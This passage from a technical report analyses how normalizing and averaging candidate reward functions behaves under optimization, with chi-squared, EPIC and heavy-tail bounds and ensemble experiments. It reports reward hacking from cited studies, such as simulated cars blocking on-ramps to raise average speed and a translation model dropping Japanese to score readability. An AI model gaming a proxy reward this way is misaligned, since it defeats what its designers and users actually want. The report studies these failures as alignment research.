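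The formula misses a shift shared by all the new states. If every new state has y = 1, then y doesn't vary among them and B's spread ratio is 0, although B gives each of these states a normalized score of 100. This is harmless while the agent chooses only among the new states, since they all get the same bonus, but it matters if the agent can also choose to stay among the old ones. Replacing Σ_T with the average squared deviations from the *training* mean accounts for this shift.

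Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying anything out, use a closely related ratio called the relative condition number of a policy. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) borrows it from earlier work on policy gradient methods and shows that an agent can learn to compete with a policy from the dataset alone if that policy's number is finite. According to *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023), this is a considerably weaker requirement than a limit on how much more often the policy visits each state than that state appears in the data. It is weaker because a few well-spread examples determine a linear function everywhere, so the data need to vary in the right directions but don't have to include every state. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives a corresponding test that uses only the data,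 which cover all directions if the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is large. In our setting the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0001.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) extends the idea to rewards learned from comparisons, and measures the covariance of the *difference* in features between the two behaviors. If both options in every comparison involve the same amount of furniture, the data don't determine y's coefficient, even if y varies widely from one comparison to the next. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) gives a guarantee that requires only coverage of feature covariances, for problems in which every policy's value is linear in the features. All of these results assume that the designer has the right list of features, and the eigenvalues can't reveal that y is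 missing from it.

### What unit variance does limit

Equal variance in training constrains how much reward functions can differ on new states, and how tightly depends on how often a state occurred in training.

Take a state that has probability p under the training distribution, and let its normalized score be z. The mean score is 0, so the other states must average −pz/(1 − p). The total variance is smallest when they all have exactly this score, and it then equals

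pz² + (1 − p) × (pz/(1 − p))² = pz²/(1 − p)

Since the variance is 1, z can be at most √((1 − p)/p). This limit is about 10 for a state with probability 1/100 in the training distribution, about 100 for 1/10,000, and about 1,000 for 1/1,000,000. The same limit applies to the average score over any group of states with total probability p. In a sample of n equally weighted states, p is 1/n, so no state in the sample can score above √(n − 1). States outside the training distribution have p = 0, so normalization does not limit their scores.

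B can reach this limit exactly. Its training spread of 0.01 would result if y were 1 in one training state out of 10,000 and 0 in all the others. In that rare state, B's normalized score and the limit on it are both 100. But y could also have a spread of 0.01 because it follows a narrow normal distribution. Values of 1 or more would then lie at least 100 standard deviations out, with a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴, and the limit would be around 10¹⁰⁸⁷. The designer can't distinguish these cases from the spread alone. In the rare-state case, the designer has at least a chance of seeing y = 1 in a large dataset.

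A policy usually visits many states, so it is useful to have a limit on averages. Let D(s) be the training probability of a state and π(s) its probability under the new policy. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far the policy has moved:

χ² = Σ (π(s) − D(s))² / D(s)

It is 0 when the two distributions are the same, and 1 when the policy stays within half of the training distribution and keeps the relative frequencies within that half.

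Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a normalized candidate's mean can move by at most √χ² when the state distribution changes from D to π. The change in the mean is Σ Z(s)(π(s) − D(s)). They write each term as the product of √D(s) Z(s) and (π(s) − D(s))/√D(s), then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Because the candidate's training mean is 0, the squares of √D(s) Z(s) add up to its training variance, which is 1. The other squares add up to χ². If a policy always goes to one state of training probability p, χ² is (1 − p)/p, so the bound is √((1 − p)/p), the same as the earlier limit on rare states.

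The same argument limits the gap between two candidates. If their training correlation is r, the difference Z₁ − Z₂ has variance 2(1 − r), so its mean moves by at most √(2(1 − r)χ²). For A and C, this is about 0.1 × √χ². A policy with χ² = 1 can separate them by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation on average, so their near-perfect agreement in training does imply close average agreement under such a policy. A gap of 10 needs a χ² of about 10,000.

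Both bounds require the policy to stay within states that have nonzero probability in training. A single visit to a state where D(s) is 0 makes χ² infinite. When an environment has billions of possible situations and the dataset has thousands, a policy can easily reach such a state.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the inequality to bound how much of an improvement in a proxy is real. If the proxy has a training correlation of r with the true reward, and a policy improves the proxy by g training standard deviations, then the true reward improves by at least

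(g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

standard deviations. Take M = 0.95x + 5y as the proxy and suppose that A is what the owner wanted, so r is 0.9986. The subtracted term is then about 0.05 × √χ². A policy with χ² = 1 that gains one standard deviation on M is certain to gain about 0.95 on A. Now consider a policy that always reaches the rare state with y = 1 and an average amount of dirt removed. It gains about 5.3 standard deviations on M, and with χ² near 10,000 the subtracted term is also about 5.3. The guaranteed improvement is zero, and the actual improvement is zero as well.

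The paper's traffic experiment shows the pattern with a proxy that someone might really choose. A few self-driving cars share a simulated highway with human drivers, and the true goal is short commutes. Under ordinary driving, average speed correlates with this goal. When the researchers trained the cars to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The true reward was about 25 times worse than under ordinary driving. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the original correlation had almost no bearing on the effects of doing so. The paper's remedy, a penalty on χ² during training, is discussed later with other limits on optimization.

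Many training methods instead measure drift with the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of π(s)/D(s) over the states that the new policy visits. It gives a much weaker guarantee here because a logarithm grows slowly. Suppose a state has a training probability of one in ten billion and a normalized score of 100,000, which unit variance permits. A policy that visits this state 0.1% of the time raises the candidate's mean score by 100 standard deviations. Its χ² is 10,000, but its KL divergence is only 0.015. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes more generally that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

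### From similar rewards to similar results

A designer ultimately cares about *regret*, the amount of true reward that an agent loses by optimizing the wrong function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure meant to predict regret by comparing reward functions directly, without training an agent on each. The measure, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes any *shaping*, meaning bonuses that cancel out over a whole path and so can't change which policy is best. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen *coverage distribution* and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1.

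EPIC includes the same normalization. Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between two rewards is half their root-mean-square difference after each is normalized to mean 0 and variance 1 on the coverage distribution. With the training distribution as coverage, the distance between A and C is about 0.05.

Their main theorem limits the regret, measured by reward R_A, of following the best policy for R_B:

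regret ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ is the root-mean-square size of R_A on the coverage distribution, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. K measures the mismatch in coverage. It is chosen so that, at every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition is at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution. The bound is proportional to K, and if an optimal policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution lacks, no finite K meets this condition.

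With the numbers for A and C, the bound is 0.8K training standard deviations per step. That is loose even with perfect coverage, where K is 1. When K is 10,000, the bound is 8,000, although by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound the two candidates can't differ by more than about 10 at that distance. (χ² is never larger than K − 1, because χ² averages the visit ratios and K uses the largest one.) The theorem is more useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does, for any fixed K, than for the numbers it gives.

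For continuous states, Gleave and colleagues replace K with a measure of how far probability has to move to get from the coverage distribution to the visited states, and they assume a limit on how steeply rewards can change between neighboring states. This assumption can prevent the problem in the two-feature setting, because a limit of 1 per unit of y excludes x + 10y. But the training data can't justify the limit, so it has to be justified some other way.

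They also built a reward function, called Mirage, to defeat their own measure. A simulated agent had to steer around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. On data from an expert, who never went near that spot, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, the same as the measured distance of the true reward from itself. On data from an agent moving at random, it was 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 for a reward model trained on reward labels. Yet an agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true reward, against −5.5 for one trained on the reward model and −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on data from a mixture of expert and random behavior, in which the agent got around the wall and then wandered.

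Mirage is artificial, and the ordinary results in the same paper are more encouraging. EPIC ranked the four learned reward functions in the same order under all three coverage distributions. In a maze with the wall moved, which was not part of their training, the two closest to the true reward also worked about as well as the true reward. Agreement on broad data often carries over to new states. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that spans all plausible transitions but leaves out impossible ones, since impossible ones take up probability and make K larger.

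In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that the theorem compares the loss with the size of the reward function instead of the range between the best and worst returns the agent could achieve. A reward function can have huge values and still leave the agent little to gain or lose, for example if most of them cancel out along every path. A loss that is small relative to ‖R_A‖ can then be nearly as large as the whole range. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC doesn't bound regret relative to this range, while their own family of distances bounds it from above and below. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one of these distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC. The new distances are less general, however, because they depend on how the environment responds to actions. Two candidates that are close in sparsely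 furnished flats may be far apart in a cluttered house, so a designer has to compute the distance again there.

Skalse and colleagues also criticize the common practice of checking a learned reward on held-out test data. This test only guarantees accuracy on the distribution the data came from, and optimizing the reward necessarily changes that distribution. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) state this conclusion in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: low training error does not guarantee low regret.

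This is compatible with the theorem of Gleave and colleagues, in which regret goes to zero as the distance does. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right except in one state, which it overrates by 100 training standard deviations, and that state has a training probability of one in a million. The mean squared error is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, or 1% of the reward's variance, which most engineers would accept. Yet an agent that finds the state and stays there can lose up to 100 standard deviations of reward at every step. If the designer holds the training distribution fixed and keeps reducing the error, the possible loss shrinks to zero. An error of 0.0001 would cap it at 10 standard deviations per step, and an error of 0.000001 would cap it at 1. But if the designer fixes an acceptable error in advance, a reward function can pass the test and still be wrong by any amount in a state that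 is rare enough.

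## What experiments show about reward models outside their training data

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested how far reward models diverge when they differ only in their random seeds. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the seed, which determined the model's starting values and its sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately.

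The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points depending on task and size. The largest Reddit models, for example, agreed with the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models differed more once the researchers used them to choose outputs. In *best-of-n*, the reference policy writes n answers and a reward model keeps the one it scores highest. When the largest Reddit models picked the best of 64 summaries, they scored their picks 2.21 points above a randomly drawn summary. The gain was 1.96 points when other models with the same pretraining scored those picks, and 1.68 points when models with a different pretraining did. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 16 40% of the time, compared with 57% for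 two models that shared pretraining. Random picks would match 6% of the time.

The gain according to the models with different pretraining was 76% of the picker's gain at both n = 2 and n = 64, so the disagreement grew in proportion to the gain. This is consistent with the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which part of every high score is luck and the proportion stays steady. In the extremal form, the 76% would fall as n rose. Best-of-64 may be too weak to produce that fall, because every summary it selects from still comes from the reference policy.

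Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further. As training went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was small and when the models had been pretrained differently. The table shows how output quality changed on the assistant task with the smallest reward models, as scored by a much larger reward model that was not used in the training.

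| Weight of the KL penalty | One reward model | Average of five fine-tuning seeds | Average of five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

A smaller penalty allows stronger optimization. With a single reward model, quality was falling at a penalty of 0.05 and had collapsed at 0.025. Averaging reward models with different pretraining delayed the decline longest, but quality was still past its peak at 0.025. The largest reward models did much better, and when those with different pretraining were averaged, quality was still rising at 0.01. All of these results may look better than they should, because the judge learned from the same preference data as the reward models. A second judge, a language model that had not seen those data, found more cases in which further optimization made the outputs worse.

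### Disagreement among newer reward models

More recent research has found the same dependence on pretraining in reward models that people use. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard, and it reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

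The ten models had been trained on different data, so the researchers also trained their own pairs, using the same preference data and settings for both base models. The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and remained after about 77,000 comparisons. With a different dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but did not close the one between either family and models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Another developer's pair still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons, though its training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's behavior.

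One-word answers are very different from the full responses in preference datasets, so scoring them does test reward models outside their training data. But Christian and colleagues compared ranks, which leave out the size of the scores. Ranks can show that two candidate reward functions order answers differently, without showing which would have more influence on the total if a designer added them together.

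Sharing a base model doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble whose members share even more than the 2023 models trained with different fine-tuning seeds. They all use the same frozen copy of a small Gemma model and differ only in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score. They still disagreed substantially on a standard benchmark. The paper rules out arbitrary zero points as the explanation, because the members also disagreed about the *difference* between the scores of the better and the worse answer, where constants cancel. But this check doesn't rule out a difference in units. If one member's scores were exactly double another's, their differences would disagree too, and normalizing would remove the whole discrepancy.

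A rank correlation avoids that problem, because rescaling can't change it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared two learned judges from different model families. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended slightly to prefer opposite answers. Disagreement can also be deliberate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits up to eight reward models whose combined votes should match how people split on a question, and finds that the models rank the same 100 continuations quite differently. A designer who normalizes and averages such a set is deciding how much weight each group's preferences get relative to the others'.

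### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment closest to the procedure in this report. Researchers usually train an agent and its reward model together, then judge the reward model by how well that agent does. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The new agent starts out behaving randomly, so it visits states that the first agent had long stopped visiting.

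One of the paper's environments is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward is for staying in the inside room. The first agent soon learned to stay there, so the reward model was trained on few examples from outside, and its scores for those cells were largely unconstrained. In some runs it gave a few of them a higher reward than any cell inside, and the paper calls these spurious peaks "reward delusions". Over 20 runs with a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward.

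McKinney and colleagues trained an ensemble of five reward models, each on its own resample of the data. They normalized each model on the states and actions sampled during training, averaged the results, and kept the scale fixed while a new agent learned. This average is the mixture M with equal credences. Every new agent trained on it did at least as well as the original agent.

Averaging the ensemble worked because its members' rewards peaked in different cells. Suppose the best inside cell has a normalized reward of 2, and one member gives some outside cell a reward of 8 while the other four give it about 0. An agent following that member alone would go outside. With the average, the outside cell scores 1.6 and the agent stays inside. The ensemble had almost no effect on the original agents, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit.

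The members had also learned the same task from resamples of the same comparisons, so their rewards presumably had similar spreads on the training data. The experiment doesn't test a candidate like R = y, where normalization would have magnified the peak a hundredfold.

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues suggests that better behavior during training can produce a reward model that is worse for training new agents. They used a simulated running robot and varied how long the first agent practiced, from 1 to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The first agent improved with more practice, but new agents trained with the resulting reward model did worse. This is likely because a skilled agent produces mostly good behavior, so the comparisons contained little information about how to get from bad behavior to good. In a small grid world, however, extra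 practice did not harm new agents. McKinney and colleagues also warn that their remedies may not work in larger systems.

### What averaging removes

The gains from averaging were smaller in the language experiments. In the Reddit task at the largest size, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the best of 64 summaries with an ordinary output of the reference policy. When a single reward model chose the best summary, it won 85.3% of the time. Averaging over five fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging over five pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles, but they used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones.

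Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a theorem that explains the gains and their limit. Suppose a designer independently draws n reward models with bounded scores from one distribution, for example by repeating the same training with new seeds. The designer averages the n models and finds the best policy for that average under a KL penalty. Let r̄ be the average over infinitely many such models. As n grows, the true reward of the designer's policy converges to that of the best policy for r̄ under the same penalty. The expected gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves the upper bound on the gap.

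The proof has two steps. First, when policies are optimized for two different reward functions, the gap in the true reward they earn is at most a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the functions on the reference policy's outputs. Second, the root-mean-square distance between r̄ and the average of n independent draws is proportional to 1/√n, as with any sample average.

If r̄ equals the true reward, enough averaging recovers the best possible policy. If r̄ contains an error, averaging converges on that error.

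For rewards between −1 and 1, the worst-case value of the constant in the first step is about 7 when the penalty has a weight of 1 and about 5 billion when the weight is 0.1. The constant grows exponentially with the size of the largest reward, so dividing a candidate by a tiny training spread increases the constant in the same way as weakening the penalty. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles.

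The theorem's assumptions also fit candidates from repeated training runs better than candidates that are rival hypotheses about what the owner wants. The theorem assumes bounded scores, which excludes the Cauchy prior from the previous section, under which the average does not converge as more candidates are added. If the candidates are "the owner wants dirt removed" and "the owner wants the furniture moved", r̄ is a compromise between the two, and there is no reason to expect it to equal what the owner wants.

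Real reward models fall between full independence and full agreement. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Five models cut the variance to a fifth when ρ = 0, but only to three fifths when ρ = 0.5, and in that case no number of models can cut it below half. Afrin and Shihab express this as an *effective size*, the number of independent judges that would do equally well. They normalized a panel of four learned judges on a separate calibration sample and found an effective size of about 1.5. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

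That estimate may be too pessimistic. Afrin and Shihab measured each judge's error against another learned judge because true quality was unavailable. Whenever the reference judge is wrong, the other four all appear to be wrong together. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in the reference looks exactly like a shared error, so some of the measured correlation may be an artifact.

The second audit used mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and panels of up to five judges picked one. On 120 test problems, the average of all five judges picked a correct answer 10% of the time and picked a wrong answer when a correct one was available 26.7% of the time. It beat the typical single judge by 2.8 percentage points and overstated the quality of its picks less than that judge did. None of five other ways of combining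 the judges, including weights fitted to the covariance of their errors, did detectably better than the plain average, but with so few correct answers to find, the test could have missed a modest improvement.

### Errors that every candidate makes

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors by reading what the trained policies wrote. In the assistant data, about 8% of answers contained a list, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, about half of all answers contained a list. This happened with three of the five reward models when used alone, and also with their average. In the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy began writing shorter summaries and leaving out numbers, and so avoided stating wrong ones.

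Some of these patterns appeared only faintly in the preference data. People had slightly favored longer summaries, for instance, but the summaries they compared were far shorter than those the policy eventually produced. The reward models all extended this slight preference in the same direction. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, an ensemble's warnings are good near the boundary between good and bad answers, but the ensemble is overconfident far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate the same way.

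Rescaling the candidates cannot remove an error they all share. Suppose each normalized candidate equals the true quality q plus a shared error c plus an error of its own. The credences sum to 1, so the mixture is q + c plus a weighted average of the separate errors. Changing the credences affects only that average. In the two-feature setting, suppose the owner cares only about x, and the candidates are x + 8y, x + 10y and x + 12y. If the designer rescales them and combines them with any positive weights, a unit of y is still worth between 8 and 12 units of x in the mixture.

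The problem can't be detected from the scores either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by noting that if the true quality were q + c and there were no shared error, every candidate would give every output the same score as before. Candidates can therefore disagree very little and still share a large error. Only outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers or a fresh human judgment, can show whether they do.

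Merging the models into a single network doesn't provide that evidence. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the parameters of several reward models. A policy trained on the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model. Merging more models delayed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. The method also requires all the models to share their pretraining, so it can't use differences in pretraining, the source of variety that helped most in the 2023 experiments.

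### When scale decides which candidate wins

Scale does matter when candidate rewards favor different outputs. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and another measured readability, and the standard method added them without rescaling. Ichihara and colleagues prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the sum equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, these correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98.

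In training runs by Ichihara and colleagues, readability varied more than accuracy, and training improved readability at the expense of accuracy. A Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese altogether. One output was an English paraphrase with a readability score of 0.99. When the researchers instead normalized each reward within every group of outputs, both scores rose slightly. A separate language model rated the resulting translations better than the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the unnormalized version.

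One reward dominated because the rewards were not normalized, so this result supports rescaling. But the researchers remeasured the spread on the policy's current outputs. A scale fixed before training would have equalized the two rewards at the start, but they could have diverged later.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to tracking such drift. Their reward model scores answers on three dimensions, roughly helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They normalize each dimension on the current group of answers before adding them. They also compute each dimension's share of the total variance before normalization and compare it with its share at the start of training. According to the paper, the shares stay steady in healthy training, but during reward hacking one dimension comes to dominate the variance. A controller then reduces that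 dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

If the starting policy's outputs serve as the training distribution, a dimension's current share divided by its original share is its squared spread ratio, up to a factor that is the same for all dimensions. The drift in shares seems to matter in practice. Switching the controller off lowered the score on a benchmark of answer quality by 3.67 percentage points after three passes through the data, and by 8.65 points after five. Using one pooled scale for all three dimensions lowered the score by about 4 points and made answers about 30% longer. But the controller changes the penalty as well as the weights, so these results don't isolate the effect of unequal shares.

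None of these experiments shows a frozen training scale causing one candidate to dominate. Umer and colleagues recompute the scale throughout training, and their three dimensions are parts of one reward model instead of competing accounts of what people want. Eisenstein and colleagues show that reward models diverge, but they don't describe rescaling them to equal spread or report how much each one contributed to the average. McKinney and colleagues froze the scale, and their mixture outperformed its members. A direct test would fix each candidate's spread on the reference policy's outputs, train a policy on the mixture, and record the standard deviation of each w_i Z_i as the outputs change. Without that measurement, the claim that normalization itself creates the imbalance rests on calculations like the one for 0.95x + 5y.

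## What strong optimization does to a normalized mixture

An optimizer that chooses states to maximize a normalized mixture M trades one candidate's normalized score against another's at the ratio of their credences. For the earlier candidates A (x, with a credence of 0.95) and B (y, with a credence of 0.05), it accepts a loss on A only if the gain on B is more than 19 times as large.

With A weighted 19 to 1 over B, B has little influence on the training data. Its score seldom moves by more than three or four standard deviations there, so it can only decide between states that A scores almost equally. But in a state where y is 1, B's normalized score is 100, and an optimizer would accept a loss of up to 5.3 standard deviations on A to reach it. That is more than the difference between an average training state and the best one in a million.

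### What the optimizer has to give up

How much A loses depends on the trade-off between A and B. Suppose the cleaning robot has four units of effort, and each unit raises either x or y by 1, starting from 0. Under M = 0.95x + 5y, the robot spends all four on shifting furniture and removes no extra dirt. Under the raw sum 0.95x + 0.05y, it would spend all four on removing dirt.

The outcome is less extreme if extra effort on one feature yields less and less. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses an example in which two features can't fall below 0 and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the robot faces this limit, its best plan has x at about 1.7 and y at about 4.1 under M, and x at about 4.2 and y at 0 under the raw sum. The robot still removes some extra dirt under M, but less than half of what it could.

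Stuart Armstrong explains this difference in *When Goodharting is optimal* using the *Pareto boundary*, the set of policies that can't be changed to score higher on one reward function without scoring lower on another. If the boundary is rounded, a compromise is usually best and a small error in the weights has a small effect. If it is flat, a small error can move the optimizer's choice from one end of the boundary to the other.

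Strong optimization does the most harm to features that no candidate includes. Neth discusses a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about an optimizer with limited resources and a proxy that covers only some of the features people care about. If increasing any feature always takes more resources, and the proxy always rises with the features it covers, then maximizing the proxy drives every other feature to its lowest possible value. A mixture has an advantage over a single candidate because it covers every feature that some candidate rewards. But if none of the candidates includes the owner's wish for quiet, the robot will make as much noise as is useful for its plan.

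Neth also points out that the theorem doesn't prove that people end up worse off. In his example, the true utility is x + y and the proxy is x alone, so maximizing the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started at x = 3 and y = 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started at x = 2 and y = 2. Whether optimization does harm depends on the starting point and on how low the neglected features can go.

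### Selection from unchanged training states

In these examples, the robot reaches states that weren't in the training data. Selection can also favor the less likely candidate when every option comes from the training distribution, if the candidates' scores have differently shaped tails.

This example uses two new, independent candidates, each normalized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first has a credence of 0.95 and normally distributed scores. The second has a credence of 0.05, and its scores follow a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to unit variance. This distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle, but far from the center, doubling a level reduces the chance of exceeding it only by a factor of eight. Normalization treats the two candidates identically because it uses only the mean and standard deviation.

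Suppose an optimizer draws n states at random and keeps the one with the highest M. Each candidate's one-in-n level, the score that one random state in n exceeds on average, is a convenient guide to the result. The last column of the table gives the first candidate's average score among the 1/n of states with the highest M.

| n | One-in-n level, first candidate | One-in-n level, second candidate | First, times 0.95 | Second, times 0.05 | First candidate's average in the top 1/n by M |
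|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 3.7 | 12.8 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 10⁶ | 4.8 | 60 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 10⁷ | 5.2 | 128 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

The normal level grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 log n). The Student level grows as the cube root of n, so it more than doubles with every tenfold increase in the number of draws. After weighting, the second candidate overtakes the first at about four million draws. Beyond that, the highest values of M mostly come from states where the second candidate's score is very high and the first candidate's score is ordinary. In the top hundredth of states by M, the first candidate averages about 2.7. A search that reaches the top ten-millionth therefore does worse by the 95% candidate than one that stops at the top hundredth.

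Choosing the best of ten million outputs gives a KL divergence of only about 15 from the reference policy. Few systems draw that many outputs for one task, but reinforcement learning can reach the same divergence without drawing millions of answers to any single prompt.

The crossover point depends far more on the tail of the second candidate's scores than on its credence. Lowering the credence from 5% to 1% only moves the crossover to about a billion draws. If the scores instead have an exponential tail, in which each extra standard deviation divides the probability by the same factor, the crossover comes after more than 10³⁰⁰ draws, too many to matter in practice. If both candidates' scores are normally distributed, there is no crossover, because the ratio of their contributions to M is the same at every n.

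Some tails fall between these cases, heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a family in which the chance of exceeding a level t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), and proves that the expected maximum of n draws grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). For θ = 1/2, this growth is proportional to (log n)^2. A second candidate with that tail and a credence of 5% would overtake the first somewhere above ten billion draws.

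A candidate can also dominate the optimizer's choice much sooner. In the version of B where y is 1 in one training state out of 10,000 and 0 in all the others, the normalized score in the rare state is 100. After weighting, B adds 5 to M in that state, more than the first candidate adds at its one-in-10,000 level. The optimizer will usually choose such a state as soon as it draws one, which takes about 10,000 draws. If y is normally distributed instead, random sampling will almost never reach y = 1, and the danger comes from an optimizer that constructs new states, such as a planner that works out how to stack the chairs.

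### When the error has a heavy tail

The Student example is a special case of theorems that Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises.

Kwa and colleagues consider an optimizer that accepts any state with U above a threshold. Two of their theorems describe what happens to the average of V among the accepted states as the threshold rises. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. If X has a heavy tail of a standard kind and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average of V falls back to its average over all states. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that strong optimization does no better than none.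 If X's tail is instead lighter than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without bound.

Suppose the first candidate in the table is the true reward. Then V is 0.95 times its score, X is 0.05 times the second candidate's score, and the conditions of the first theorem hold. The average in the last column will keep falling, to about 0.2 at 10⁸ and eventually to 0. If a normal candidate replaces the Student candidate, the conditions of the second theorem hold and the average rises forever. The error has the same variance in both cases, so the designer can't tell from the normalized variance which outcome to expect.

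The other theorems concern a policy trained with a KL penalty. For a heavy-tailed proxy, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They construct these policies by choosing a high reward level t and raising the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward then rises by at least about c, however large t is, while the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average under these policies can't end up above its average under the reference policy. If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true utility, the true utility of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true utility has no upper limit.

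These are statements about what policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think an actual training run would be more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to settle on one of the low-divergence policies.

### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which theorem applies in practice. One was a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia, and the other was Starling, which has 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

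Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found had a reward only about 2 points above average and was extremely improbable under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy could instead gain a lot for a small divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a much higher peak remains possible.

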